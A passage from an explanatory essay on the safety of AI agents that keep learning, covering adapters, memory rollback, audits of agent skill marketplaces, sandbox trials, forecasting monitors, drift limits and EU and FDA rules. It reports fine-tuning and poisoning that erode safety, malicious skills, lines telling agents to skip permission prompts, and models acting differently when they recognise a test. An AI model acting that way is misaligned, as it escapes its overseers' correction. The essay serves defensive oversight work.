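If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 0.4% as many as in W.

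As with GEN-1.5's brief fine-tuning, the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, and even small updates can weaken safety training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that brief training of this kind on the user's own prompt, without any harmful data, raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 17% across several open models. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is vulnerable because developers usually add it late and it may affect the model only superficially.

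A few bad examples can also have a wide effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with incorrect medical advice. When 1% of the examples were bad, the rate of dishonesty on a general honesty test rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. These increases are relative to the original models, so the fine-tuning itself may account for part of them. In another experiment, models also became more dishonest after training on answers preferred by simulated biased users. A company that trains on its customers' reactions could get the same result even if none of the customers are malicious.

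Agents may soon be able to store a lesson in their weights as quickly as they can write a note. One commenter on a blog post about continual learning points to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. The method uses a second network to generate an adapter from a document, without the usual training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that practical weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume.

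### The case for keeping what agents learn in text

Text is easier to inspect, correct and delete than weights. An overseer can compare two versions of a text file and read what changed, but comparing two versions of the weights gives her only millions of numbers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that if an agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what the agent kept rather than everything it was shown.

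One disadvantage of text is that anyone can copy it. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, another agent can take on its habits by loading them, without copying the much larger weights. Voyager's library helped AutoGPT this way, and a bad skill could spread the same way. According to the essay, text may be more dangerous than weights in this respect, but agents that share memories nobody can read are a greater concern.

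An inspector also may not be able to tell how an agent will use a note just by reading it. The memories in Zhao and colleagues' study were all harmless, and AFlow's three-answer workflow looked harmless too, so an inspector could have read every line of either and approved it. To find out how a note changes the agent's behavior, she has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without it, including some tasks the agent should refuse.

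These objections are reasons to test what agents store and control where it goes, but they don't make weights easier to inspect. A more fundamental objection is that text may not be able to hold everything an agent needs to learn.

### Whether text is enough

Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) and the discussion below it set out this objection. Byrnes argues that a language model's understanding has to be in its weights. He imagines training a model on data without linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then putting a linear algebra textbook into its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the book.

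To produce each token, a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through a chain of new ideas in one pass, as in linear algebra, where a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. The model can write notes for itself, but it has to interpret them with the same weights on the next pass, so in his view they only make the textbook longer. By contrast, a human student's brain changes as she reads the same book for weeks.

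One commenter replies that writing does help, because it feeds the results of late layers back to the early ones. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 sequential steps, though it can pass results back only through the words it writes. With training, a model might learn to explain a new idea to itself so well that the early layers can use it immediately. The commenter also thinks AI systems might be able to automate AI research and development without learning anything as deep and new as linear algebra would be to Byrnes's imagined model.

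Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote in March 2026, and both sides rely mainly on reasoning about how the networks work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a position close to the commenter's, arguing with fair confidence that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It notes that attempts to update weights during use usually either cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it gains new ones, or allow only very small changes.

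For much everyday work, the disagreement may not matter. A bookkeeping agent already knows what fees and deposits are and needs to learn only how one processor combines them, which can be written down in a paragraph. If Byrnes is right, the pressure to update weights will be greatest for agents that do original research, and people would also find it hardest to judge what those agents have learned.

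### Undoing what an agent has learned

Rollback means returning an agent to an earlier state. The method and its cost depend on where the lesson is.

| Where the lesson is | How to remove it | What else is lost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | End the session, or restart from an earlier copy of the context | Anything useful learned since then | Notes the agent saved during the session |
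| Memory or skill file | Delete the entry, or restore an earlier version | Little, if the entry is separate | Copies, and other entries based on it |
| Adapter | Stop loading it, or load an earlier one | Everything else that adapter had learned | Notes and transcripts that contain the lesson |
| Main weights | Load an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since that checkpoint | Notes and transcripts that contain the lesson |

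*MemEvoBench* (2026) provides some direct evidence that removing memories helps. In one experiment, unsafe responses fell substantially when the researchers removed a faulty memory, as one would expect if the model's weights stayed the same.

Deleting one file is often not enough. Suppose the bookkeeper deletes the note that tells her agent to post leftovers as "bank charges". The agent may already have written a second skill, for closing the month, that includes the same step in different words. To find it, she needs to know which notes came from which. Mao and colleagues' proposed safeguard records each skill's origin, revisions and results in later tasks. A variant designed to preserve more of each skill's useful steps can also reversibly quarantine a doubtful skill before retiring it.

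Adapters need similar records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what developers still need before they can treat an adapter as a reliable recovery point: its scope, where it has been deployed, when the system activates it, and a way to reverse it. Rollback is simple only while the adapter is separate. A developer who has permanently added BA to W and kept neither the adapter nor the old weights can no longer remove the adapter to restore those weights.

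In Shao and colleagues' update rule, the state c includes the model, memory, tools and workflow, so an overseer who wants to return to round 50 needs copies of all four from that round. If she restores the weights but keeps the later memories, the agent can pick up the unwanted habit again from its notes. Shao and colleagues' checklist for developers therefore includes a tamper-proof log of changes, saved versions with the known safe ones marked, and a tested rollback procedure.

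The other precaution concerns f and r. If the overseer restores the customer service agent to round 50 but leaves the rating system as it was, the next customer who gets an undeserved refund and leaves five stars will teach the agent the same lesson. She has to correct the feedback, or stop the agent from learning from it, before restarting the agent.

Restoring the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The refunds have gone out, and the bookkeeper's ledger still contains the wrong entries. She can find those entries quickly if the harness recorded which version of each note the agent used for each entry. Without that record, she has to check every reconciliation since the agent first saved the note.

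## Reviewing a skill before an agent may use it

Rolling back a bad lesson starts only after someone notices the damage. Reviewing the lesson before it takes effect is usually easier, and skill libraries allow this because saving a skill and loading it are separate steps that the harness can control.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes checks made when an agent writes a skill, checks made when it invokes one, and periodic checks of the whole library. The first kind can be thorough because it happens only once per skill. Checks made when the agent invokes a skill have to be quick, but they can take the current task into account.

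### Origin and version

A reviewer needs to know who wrote a skill and whether the text she approves is the text the agent will load. Public marketplaces do not always guarantee either. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Two of the marketplaces linked to the author's project page instead of keeping a copy of the skill. For 121 skills, the author had abandoned that page, and a stranger could have registered its address and replaced the skill. The researchers recommend fixed snapshots and stronger checks on publishers' identities.

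A skill can also change after approval if it fetches instructions from a web address each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk, they advise developers to put everything a skill needs into its package.

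A content hash, a short string computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a loaded skill stay fixed for the whole session. If the agent tries to edit it, a person has to decide whether to allow the edit, and the harness logs the hashes from before and after. An edited skill must pass verification again before the next session.

The origin of a skill that an agent wrote itself is the set of attempts it came from. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a system from the company Zep, labels a skill "provisional" if one family of attempts supports it and "corroborated" if two or more do. The bookkeeping agent's routine, learned in half an hour on one bank statement, would be provisional.

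According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), the event logs of Claude Code and Codex record which skill an agent used but not which revision. Someone investigating a wrong ledger entry could not tell from such a log whether the agent had used the approved revision.

### What audits of public skills have found

Static analysis means inspecting code without running it, for example to find lines that read passwords or send data to an outside address. Most skill scanners combine it with a language model that reads the skill's instructions.

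Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used both methods on 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one of 14 vulnerable patterns in 26.1% of them. On a sample labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out:

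26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%.

"Vulnerable" here includes deliberate malice, careless code, and patterns such as overly broad file access that may never harm anyone. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice. Skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of containing a vulnerable pattern.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for malicious behavior by running skills. They used static analysis and a language model to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and 762 showed suspicious activity. Two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed 147 of them within 30 days of the researchers reporting them.

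The true number is probably higher. Each test run stopped after 60 seconds, and when the researchers re-examined a sample of unconfirmed candidates, most contained code that had not run in that time. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that the first stage passed. Still, the 26.1% and 0.16% figures are compatible, because the first counts skills that could do harm and the second counts only those shown to attempt it.

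Scanners often disagree about the same skill. Holzbauer and colleagues studied 27,111 skills on one marketplace that five scanners had all examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. When the researchers compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they belonged to, only 15 still looked suspicious. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a common false alarm, in which a scanner flags a skill for reading its own access key to call its own service.

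*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that scanners also miss many skills that need human review. Two annotators reviewed 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing the scanners' results. The three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought a person should look at. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24% still deserved a look. These rates describe a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, and may differ for the rest of the marketplace.

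Holzbauer and colleagues asked whether a flagged skill was malicious, while Xiong and Zhang asked whether it raised any concern worth a person's time. A flag is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a clean scan is a poor reason to skip the review. Feedback from other users is little help, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### Instructions that reduce oversight

In the 157 malicious skills, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in the written instructions, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have missed most of them. A language model can read the instructions, but its findings depend on what someone asks it to look for.

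In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from GitHub for lines that tell an agent to proceed with less human control. Such lines are usually not malicious. The search used 36 patterns, such as "without asking", and produced 1.37 million candidate lines, including sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code.

A keyword search cannot determine whether such a line loosens or tightens oversight. For example, "Push without confirmation" loosens it under the heading "Workflow" but tightens it under the heading "Never". Sanko and Tian therefore wrote detailed labelling rules and applied them by hand to 2,097 lines. A language model independently labelled 1,000 of these as a second coder. They then trained a classifier to label the rest.

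In the hand-labelled sample, weighted to represent the distinct candidate lines, 13.3% of lines loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it. The classifier found at least one loosening line in about one in seventeen skills, or 88,000. The most common kind of loosening line, at 33.9%, used options that make a program skip its permission prompts. Another 27.4% were instructions not to ask for confirmation, and 16.0% were instructions not to stop.

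Most of these lines probably exist for convenience, since waiting for a person to approve every software installation is tedious. But 70.1% of them apply unconditionally. An author may write "proceed without asking" for a disposable test project, and an agent with access to a company's accounts may then receive the same line.

Skills that can do more damage are also more likely to contain lines that loosen oversight. Among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, Sanko and Tian found that those that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, but did not have more tightening lines. Skills that save changes to version control, which keeps a project's history, were an exception, with twice the odds of a tightening line. A project's popularity made no difference.

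Loosening lines spread mainly from a few sources. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that, among families with loosening lines, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies of skills containing them. People who adapted a skill rarely changed its oversight instructions. Half of all occurrences of loosening lines came from 960 distinct lines, which a small team could read. Correcting the original skills would protect future users, but existing copies would also need updating.

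Sanko and Tian also tested two open-source scanners, from Cisco and NVIDIA, on 400 lines, of which 61 loosened oversight. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 2% of the loosening lines and NVIDIA's caught 21%. With GPT-5.4, they caught 15% and 46%, but most of their flags were wrong. Some of the lines they flagged were safeguards, such as "do not auto-approve". When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 their own labelling rules instead, it caught 61% of the loosening lines, and 71% of its flags were correct. The scanners had used the same model to look for malice, so most of the improvement must have come from asking about oversight.

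To see what this means for a reviewer, take 1,000 candidate lines, of which 133 loosen oversight:

caught = 133 × 0.61 ≈ 81

missed = 133 − 81 = 52

wrongly flagged = 81 / 0.71 − 81 ≈ 33

| Method | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked about oversight | 81 | 52 | 33 |
| NVIDIA's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 61 | 72 | 165 |

With the oversight question, the reviewer reads 114 lines instead of 1,000, and about seven in ten are real cases. This calculation uses the precision measured on the test set, but precision falls when real cases are rarer, and they make up 13% of the lines here compared with 15% in the test set. If the model instead wrongly flags the same share of other lines as it did in the test, the reviewer would see about 38 wrong flags, which hardly changes the amount of work.

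The lines that never became candidates are a more serious uncertainty. Sanko and Tian estimate that their 36 patterns found only 32% of all loosening lines, with a range from 14% to 75%. A process that checks only candidate lines would catch about 20% of the total (0.61 × 0.32). A developer with the budget should give the model the whole file.

### What reading a skill cannot show

Sanko and Tian examined the instructions in skills but did not test whether agents follow them. An agent that follows a skill may also do things its text does not mention. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 40 skills with the 93 commands that an agent issued while following them. Only 3.2% of the agent's commands matched the text exactly, while 60.2% were rewritten versions of commands in the text and 36.6% were of a type that did not appear in it.

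Most of these departures may be harmless. In one case, a command failed, so the agent downloaded the file before reading it. The 40 skills were also a narrow selection, since the researchers needed documents with fairly specific commands. But a reviewer who approves a skill's text has not approved a fixed list of actions.

Reviewers also can't tell from reading a skill whether an agent would ever reach a dangerous step, or whether the skill would be the cause. *SkillSentry* (2026) therefore bases its verdict on whether the skill caused an effect during a trial run that went beyond its description.

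### A trial run in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act without affecting real files or accounts. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a typical sandbox test. The test harness starts an agent with only one skill enabled, gives it a task, suitable files, and fake passwords, and records every action and side effect. If the skill needs an outside service such as email, the harness simulates it.

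*TRUSS* (2026) uses trial runs to check whether a skill works as well as whether it is safe. To measure how much the skill helps, it pairs each run with one where the agent has the same task but no skill. A single run is not enough for either purpose, because an agent can act differently each time even on the same task. Even ten clean runs cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of harm as high as

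1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A run may also end before testing anything, for instance because the agent refused the task or ran out of time. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) labels such runs "inconclusive" so that nobody mistakes them for passes. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that a run with no observed malicious action does not show that a skill is benign.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that makes a trial run and an audit part of the learning process. Its agents write small programs, called guardrail tools, that check whether another agent's planned actions are safe. EVOLVE runs each new tool in a sandbox, and a separate auditing agent examines the code and the results for ten kinds of security flaw. If it finds one, it repairs the tool and checks it again, for at most three rounds.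 EVOLVE discards tools that still fail and adds the others to its library.

Before the audit, more than 20% of the tools written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o had vulnerabilities, although their purpose was safety. The audit reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools. Language models did the auditing and the final scoring, and both steps checked for ten kinds of flaw, so the remaining tools could have problems that neither step would catch.

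An audit for security flaws also cannot show whether a tool does its job correctly. The bookkeeping agent's "bank charges" routine contains no security flaw, so it would pass. To catch its mistakes, the reviewer needs a practice ledger with known correct entries.

### Skills with learned boundaries

Many skills work well in one situation and badly in another, so a reviewer should also ask when an agent may use them. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLHARNESS*, had agents learn these limits together with the skill. Their agents operate websites and desktop programs. Each stored strategy has three kinds of information besides its purpose:

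- success patterns, which describe what to do and how to recognise that it is done
- lessons from failed attempts
- risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill, such as the user's consent before it submits personal data

The agent sets itself practice tasks, and a language model extracts this information from successes, failures and detected violations of a safety policy. When the agent later retrieves a skill, it checks whether the guards hold for what is on the screen. If they don't, it plans the next action without the stored steps.

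The researchers reviewed the learned skills against the safety policies of a web benchmark. One of SkillHarness's 46 skills (2.2%) was unsafe, compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for two earlier methods. The paper's headline reduction of 57.1% is the difference in percentage points between SkillHarness's unsafe rate and the average rate of the other two. On another benchmark, where web pages contained hostile instructions, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time with the boundaries and 10.8% without them.

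The agents were still far from reliable. In the first benchmark, SkillHarness completed at most 31.3% of tasks within the safety policy, up from 14.2% for an agent without skills. The guards cover only risks that the agent encountered in practice, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guards can miss unfamiliar ones. The system stores no guards without a written safety policy, so people still have to decide what counts as a violation.

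People can also write boundaries themselves. Sanko and Tian suggest adding a short condition to lines that loosen restrictions, such as allowing the agent to skip a prompt only in automated tests. The bookkeeper could limit her agent's routine to one card processor and one fee schedule, and require it to stop if any amount remains unexplained.

### Checking again when the setting changes

An approved skill can become dangerous even if its text doesn't change. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same instructions can give an agent different powers in different installations, because the harness controls which tools the agent may use. A skill that deletes temporary files may be safe on a test machine and destructive on a company server. A new model can also follow the same instructions differently. A harness can therefore suspend approval when the model, the permissions or the type of task changes.

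New versions of a skill need checking too, but *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which traced the revisions of 3,159 skills, notes that most evaluations test only one version. *Skill-V* (2026) automates part of this checking. Each of its skills includes a rubric for judging whether an attempt succeeded. When a language model proposes a revision, the system tests the new rubric on recorded attempts with known outcomes and rejects the revision if the new rubric is less accurate than the old one.

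Recorded attempts can only test a skill in situations the agent has already encountered. If the bookkeeper's firm starts using a second card processor, replaying January's deposits will still give a perfect result. She has to let the agent try the routine on a practice copy of the new processor's deposits and check the entries herself before it changes the real ledger.

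## Testing and approving a system that goes on learning

Testers have to examine the whole system repeatedly as it learns, as well as individual skills, because reviewing skills one at a time cannot show what they do together. Zhao and colleagues' agents, for example, became less careful even though every stored memory was harmless. Somebody also has to decide how much the system may change before it needs a new approval.

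### Following a system as it learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers study how a system's behaviour changes over time, which they call its trajectory, as well as the version at release. A system's full internal state z is too large to compare across products, so they summarise it in a behavioural profile, b. The profile records what the system can do, such as planning ahead, and what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests. The trajectory is the series of profiles b_{s,t}, where s is the session and t is the turn. Two agents with the same profile at release can end up with different ones because they work for different customers.

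To observe trajectories before release, testers would use a sandbox:

1. They start several copies of the system and give each one a long series of tasks over many sessions.
2. After each answer, the copy receives feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated user or its own reflection. It then learns in whatever way the product does, whether in its context window, an external store or its weights.
3. At regular intervals, the testers pause learning and run ordinary tests of ability and safety.
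4. They record the profile, let the copy resume learning, and repeat the cycle.

Pausing learning during a test keeps the test questions from becoming part of the system's experience. Chan's slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warn that models may adapt to repeated tests. Pausing is easy when an agent keeps its lessons in text, because testers can copy the store, test an agent that uses the copy, and then delete the copy.

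The tasks can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the system, or from the system itself if it chooses what to do next. Scripts suit controlled comparisons and planned attacks. With simulated users, an early answer can affect later tasks. For example, a customer who got an undeserved refund may come back for another.

The company that sells the bookkeeping agent could run 50 copies through a simulated year and test each one every simulated month on a ledger whose correct entries are known. The company would then know how many copies were using "bank charges" by December, which month each one started, and what had happened just before.

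Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for ability, already uses part of this approach. According to *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), it separates what a model could do at the start from what it gained through experience, then tests whether the gain survives a change in the environment. The same separation would help with safety, since a refusal rate of 90% is more worrying in an agent that began at 99% than in one that began at 85%.

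### A monitor that forecasts behaviour

No sandbox can include every customer, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using its records to train a forecasting monitor. Each training example consists of the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile that testers measured afterwards. If g is the monitor, x an input and h the number of turns ahead, the forecast is

b̂_{t+h} = g(z_t, x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+h}).

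After release, the monitor would read the state of a customer's agent and forecast its behavior. For example, it might give a 30% chance that the agent's refusal rate will fall below an agreed limit within 20 turns. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The monitor should also raise an alarm when its forecasts become less certain or when a series of inputs looks like an attack.

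Forecasts further ahead are harder because nobody knows the future inputs, and some of those inputs depend on what the agent does. The monitor then has to predict what the customer will do as well as what the agent will do.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, in which Eric Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window. Forecasting the behaviour of an agent with a year of stored notes is much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a plan for doing so but no results.

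### Two ways a forecast can fail

A monitor can learn from sandbox records only if similar starting points lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system, small differences grow roughly as

δ_n = δ_0 · e^(λn),

where δ_0 is the difference at the start, n is the number of sessions and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Suppose a difference doubles with every session. Two agents whose refusal rates differ by 0.1 percentage points would then differ by almost 13 points after seven sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 3.3 sessions, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, even though the equations are well understood.

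The other obstacle is that a system can have several stable end states, called attractors, and a sandbox reveals only those that its runs happen to reach. Suppose the bookkeeping agent saves a note after each reconciliation and always follows the routine with the most notes. Once "bank charges" is ahead, every use adds another note in its favour, and the agent never goes back. An agent that starts with correct splits keeps making them for the same reason. If one customer in twenty has an early history that leads to the bad routine, the chance that 20 sandbox runs all end well is

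0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

Testers can show that a system is chaotic with one pair of diverging runs, or that it has a bad attractor with one run that ends badly. No number of good runs can prove that the system has neither problem, and an attacker can search for the rare inputs that the testers missed.

Developers can make both problems less likely. Under a contractive update rule, differences shrink instead of growing. If they halved with every session, a gap of 10 points would fall below 0.1 after seven sessions. But the effects of old lessons, including useful ones, would probably fade too. The way an agent explores also matters. An agent that seeks novelty visits more of its possible states, so testers see more of them in the sandbox, but small differences affect it more strongly. An agent that avoids surprises is less sensitive to them but may settle into a habit that is hard to break.

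### Objections to testing trajectories

The most serious objection that Pacchiardi and colleagues answer is that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that only experiments can settle this, and that testers can start with today's agents, which already learn from their context windows and stored notes. This is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the method will work.

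Output filters and other existing monitors may not be sufficient for a system that goes on learning. Filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but developers calibrate many monitors on the version they release. As the system learns, these monitors may miss new kinds of failure or raise false alarms about things the system has learned to do properly.

Some developers already fine-tune and attack a model before release to explore how it might behave, but those tests do not use information about what a particular customer's agent has experienced. Running a full set of tests after every learning step is the usual practice in research on continual learning, but it suits only a system that learns a short list of defined tasks.

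Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that all of this is voluntary. A developer can choose a learning method that makes its product hard to test, and market pressure will discourage only some developers from doing so.

### What a short test misses

Testers also have to decide how often to test and how many questions to ask. If a share p of the system's answers is unsafe, the chance that n independent questions produce no unsafe answer is (1 − p)^n, the same formula used earlier for clean attempts.

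| Unsafe answers | Chance that ten questions reveal none | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A ten-question test will usually detect a collapse in safety but will usually miss a rise to 5%.

Splitting the same number of test questions into smaller, more frequent tests catches a lasting change earlier, although each clean result is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose an agent receives 100 risky requests a day and, just after a test, begins to answer 5% of them unsafely. If testers ask 60 questions every 30 days, they will see an unsafe answer after an average of 31 days, by which time the agent will have given customers about 157 unsafe answers. If they ask ten questions every five days, the monthly total is the same, but the average delay falls to 12 days and the number of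 unsafe answers to about 62.

Frequent tests can also catch changes that later disappear. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks throughout training and found that performance on earlier tasks often dropped sharply when a new one began, then partly recovered. Researchers who tested only after each task had missed these drops. A customer who used such a system during a drop would have received worse answers.

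Detecting a rise in unsafe answers takes many more questions if the approved version already gave some. If 2% of its answers were unsafe, a single unsafe answer from a later version is poor evidence that anything has changed. Testers would need about 590 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

These costs multiply with the number of versions. Chan imagines that every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, has its own model that updates every minute. A 59-question test after each update would require

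500 × 1,440 × 59 ≈ 42 million

questions a day. Automatic graders could handle some of this work, but Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually.

### Building months of memory for a test

Test results also depend on what the agent remembers. After six months at work, an agent may have notes about customers, corrections, exceptions and unfinished jobs, and in a test these must agree with one another and with the company's files. If a tester invents a note about a customer who disputed an invoice in March, the ledger, the emails and April's notes must all be consistent with the dispute. An agent that finds a contradiction may spend the test investigating it, or may conclude that it is being tested.

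Test results can be misleading if a system suspects it is being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system may behave strategically once it recognises a sandbox. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this could develop without any intention to deceive, because a model might learn to associate formal, systematic questions with testing and answer them more cautiously than customers' questions.

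Testers could let simulated users work with the agent for many simulated months, which should produce a more coherent history than writing the notes directly. But language models would probably play those users, and the models may not complain, forget or change their minds the way people do. Testers could instead copy the memory of a real customer's agent, but the customer would have to agree, and the copy would cover only one history that has already happened.

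Metamorphic testing takes less work and doesn't require the tester to know the right answer. The tester changes something that should make no difference and compares the results. For example, the bookkeeping agent should split a deposit the same way if the customer has a different name. Chan lists this among the methods that might still work for systems that keep learning, but notes that nobody has yet applied it to them and that it would probably not be enough by itself.

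### Drift limits, logs and expiry dates

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several rules that do not depend on an accurate forecast. One is a drift limit, which sets how much a system may change from the version testers evaluated before it automatically needs a new evaluation.

The essay does not specify how to measure the distance. Changes in weights are a poor measure, as GEN-1.5's brief fine-tuning showed, and a stored text skill changes no weights at all. A distance between behaviours is more useful. One option is to compare the probabilities of different responses y, such as complying, refusing or asking a question, to the same test requests x:

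D_t = average over x of ½ Σ_y | p(y | z_t, x) − p(y | z_0, x) |

Here z_0 is the state that testers evaluated and z_t is the current state. If the chance of refusing a request falls from 90% to 75% and the chance of complying rises from 5% to 20%, the distance for that request is 15 percentage points.

An average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 requests and now always complies with one especially harmful request that it used to refuse. If its other answers stay the same, D rises by only one point. Dangerous requests therefore need a separate, much stricter limit.

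The essay also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned from use. If the system learns by updating its weights, a log can record the data behind each update, but not what the model learned from it.

Another proposal is to keep the safety behaviour in fixed components and let only other components learn. An agent with frozen weights and a text store is already roughly separated in this way. Separation is not enough on its own, because what the learning components learn can change how the system uses the fixed ones, as the experiments with stored memories showed.

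The Oxford essay therefore also considers looking inside the network. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every update, perhaps before behaviour visibly changed. But current methods mostly describe a model that does not change. An agent that learns through notes would still have the features, so researchers would have to check whether they still become active when they should.

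Finally, evaluations could have expiry dates. Suppose developers estimate from sandbox tests that the rate of unsafe answers will rise by at most 0.5 percentage points a week, and the agreed limit is a rise of 5 points. An evaluation would then be valid for ten weeks. This works only if the agent changes gradually, but one undeserved refund was apparently enough to change Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. Events such as a new tool, a new kind of task or an unusual reward should therefore trigger an earlier test.

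### Approving changes in advance under EU law

A regulator can also approve planned changes before they happen. The European Union's AI Act allows this for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually its developer, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

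The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Such a modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper was published by CERRE, a think tank on regulation, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

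Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's explanation of the rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

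Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring agent might learn what a good candidate looks like from its own shortlists. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, understand its capacities and limitations, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Understanding the system is harder if it has learned new skills since its overseers were trained.

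None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page notes that an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm also says that systems already on the market are exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly. If a system keeps learning, people will have to decide when what it has learned amounts to a significant change in its design.

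Small changes are hard to regulate under this kind of law. If each of 20 updates widens the gap between two groups' chances of reaching a shortlist by half a percentage point, no single update looks important, but together they add 10 points. CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not require a new assessment. As a possible safeguard, it suggests periodically reviewing whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification.

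An approved change to one system can also cause trouble in another. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses a program that scores patients' risk before surgery. The program's provider recalibrates the scores under a plan declared in advance, making them more accurate for elderly patients. A second program uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. It has not changed, but it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may give worse warnings. An assessment of the first program alone would not reveal this.

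### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, sets out three parts:

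- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. They should be few, specific and possible to test, and the device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether the changes will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the performance that the new version must achieve.
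- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another, and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

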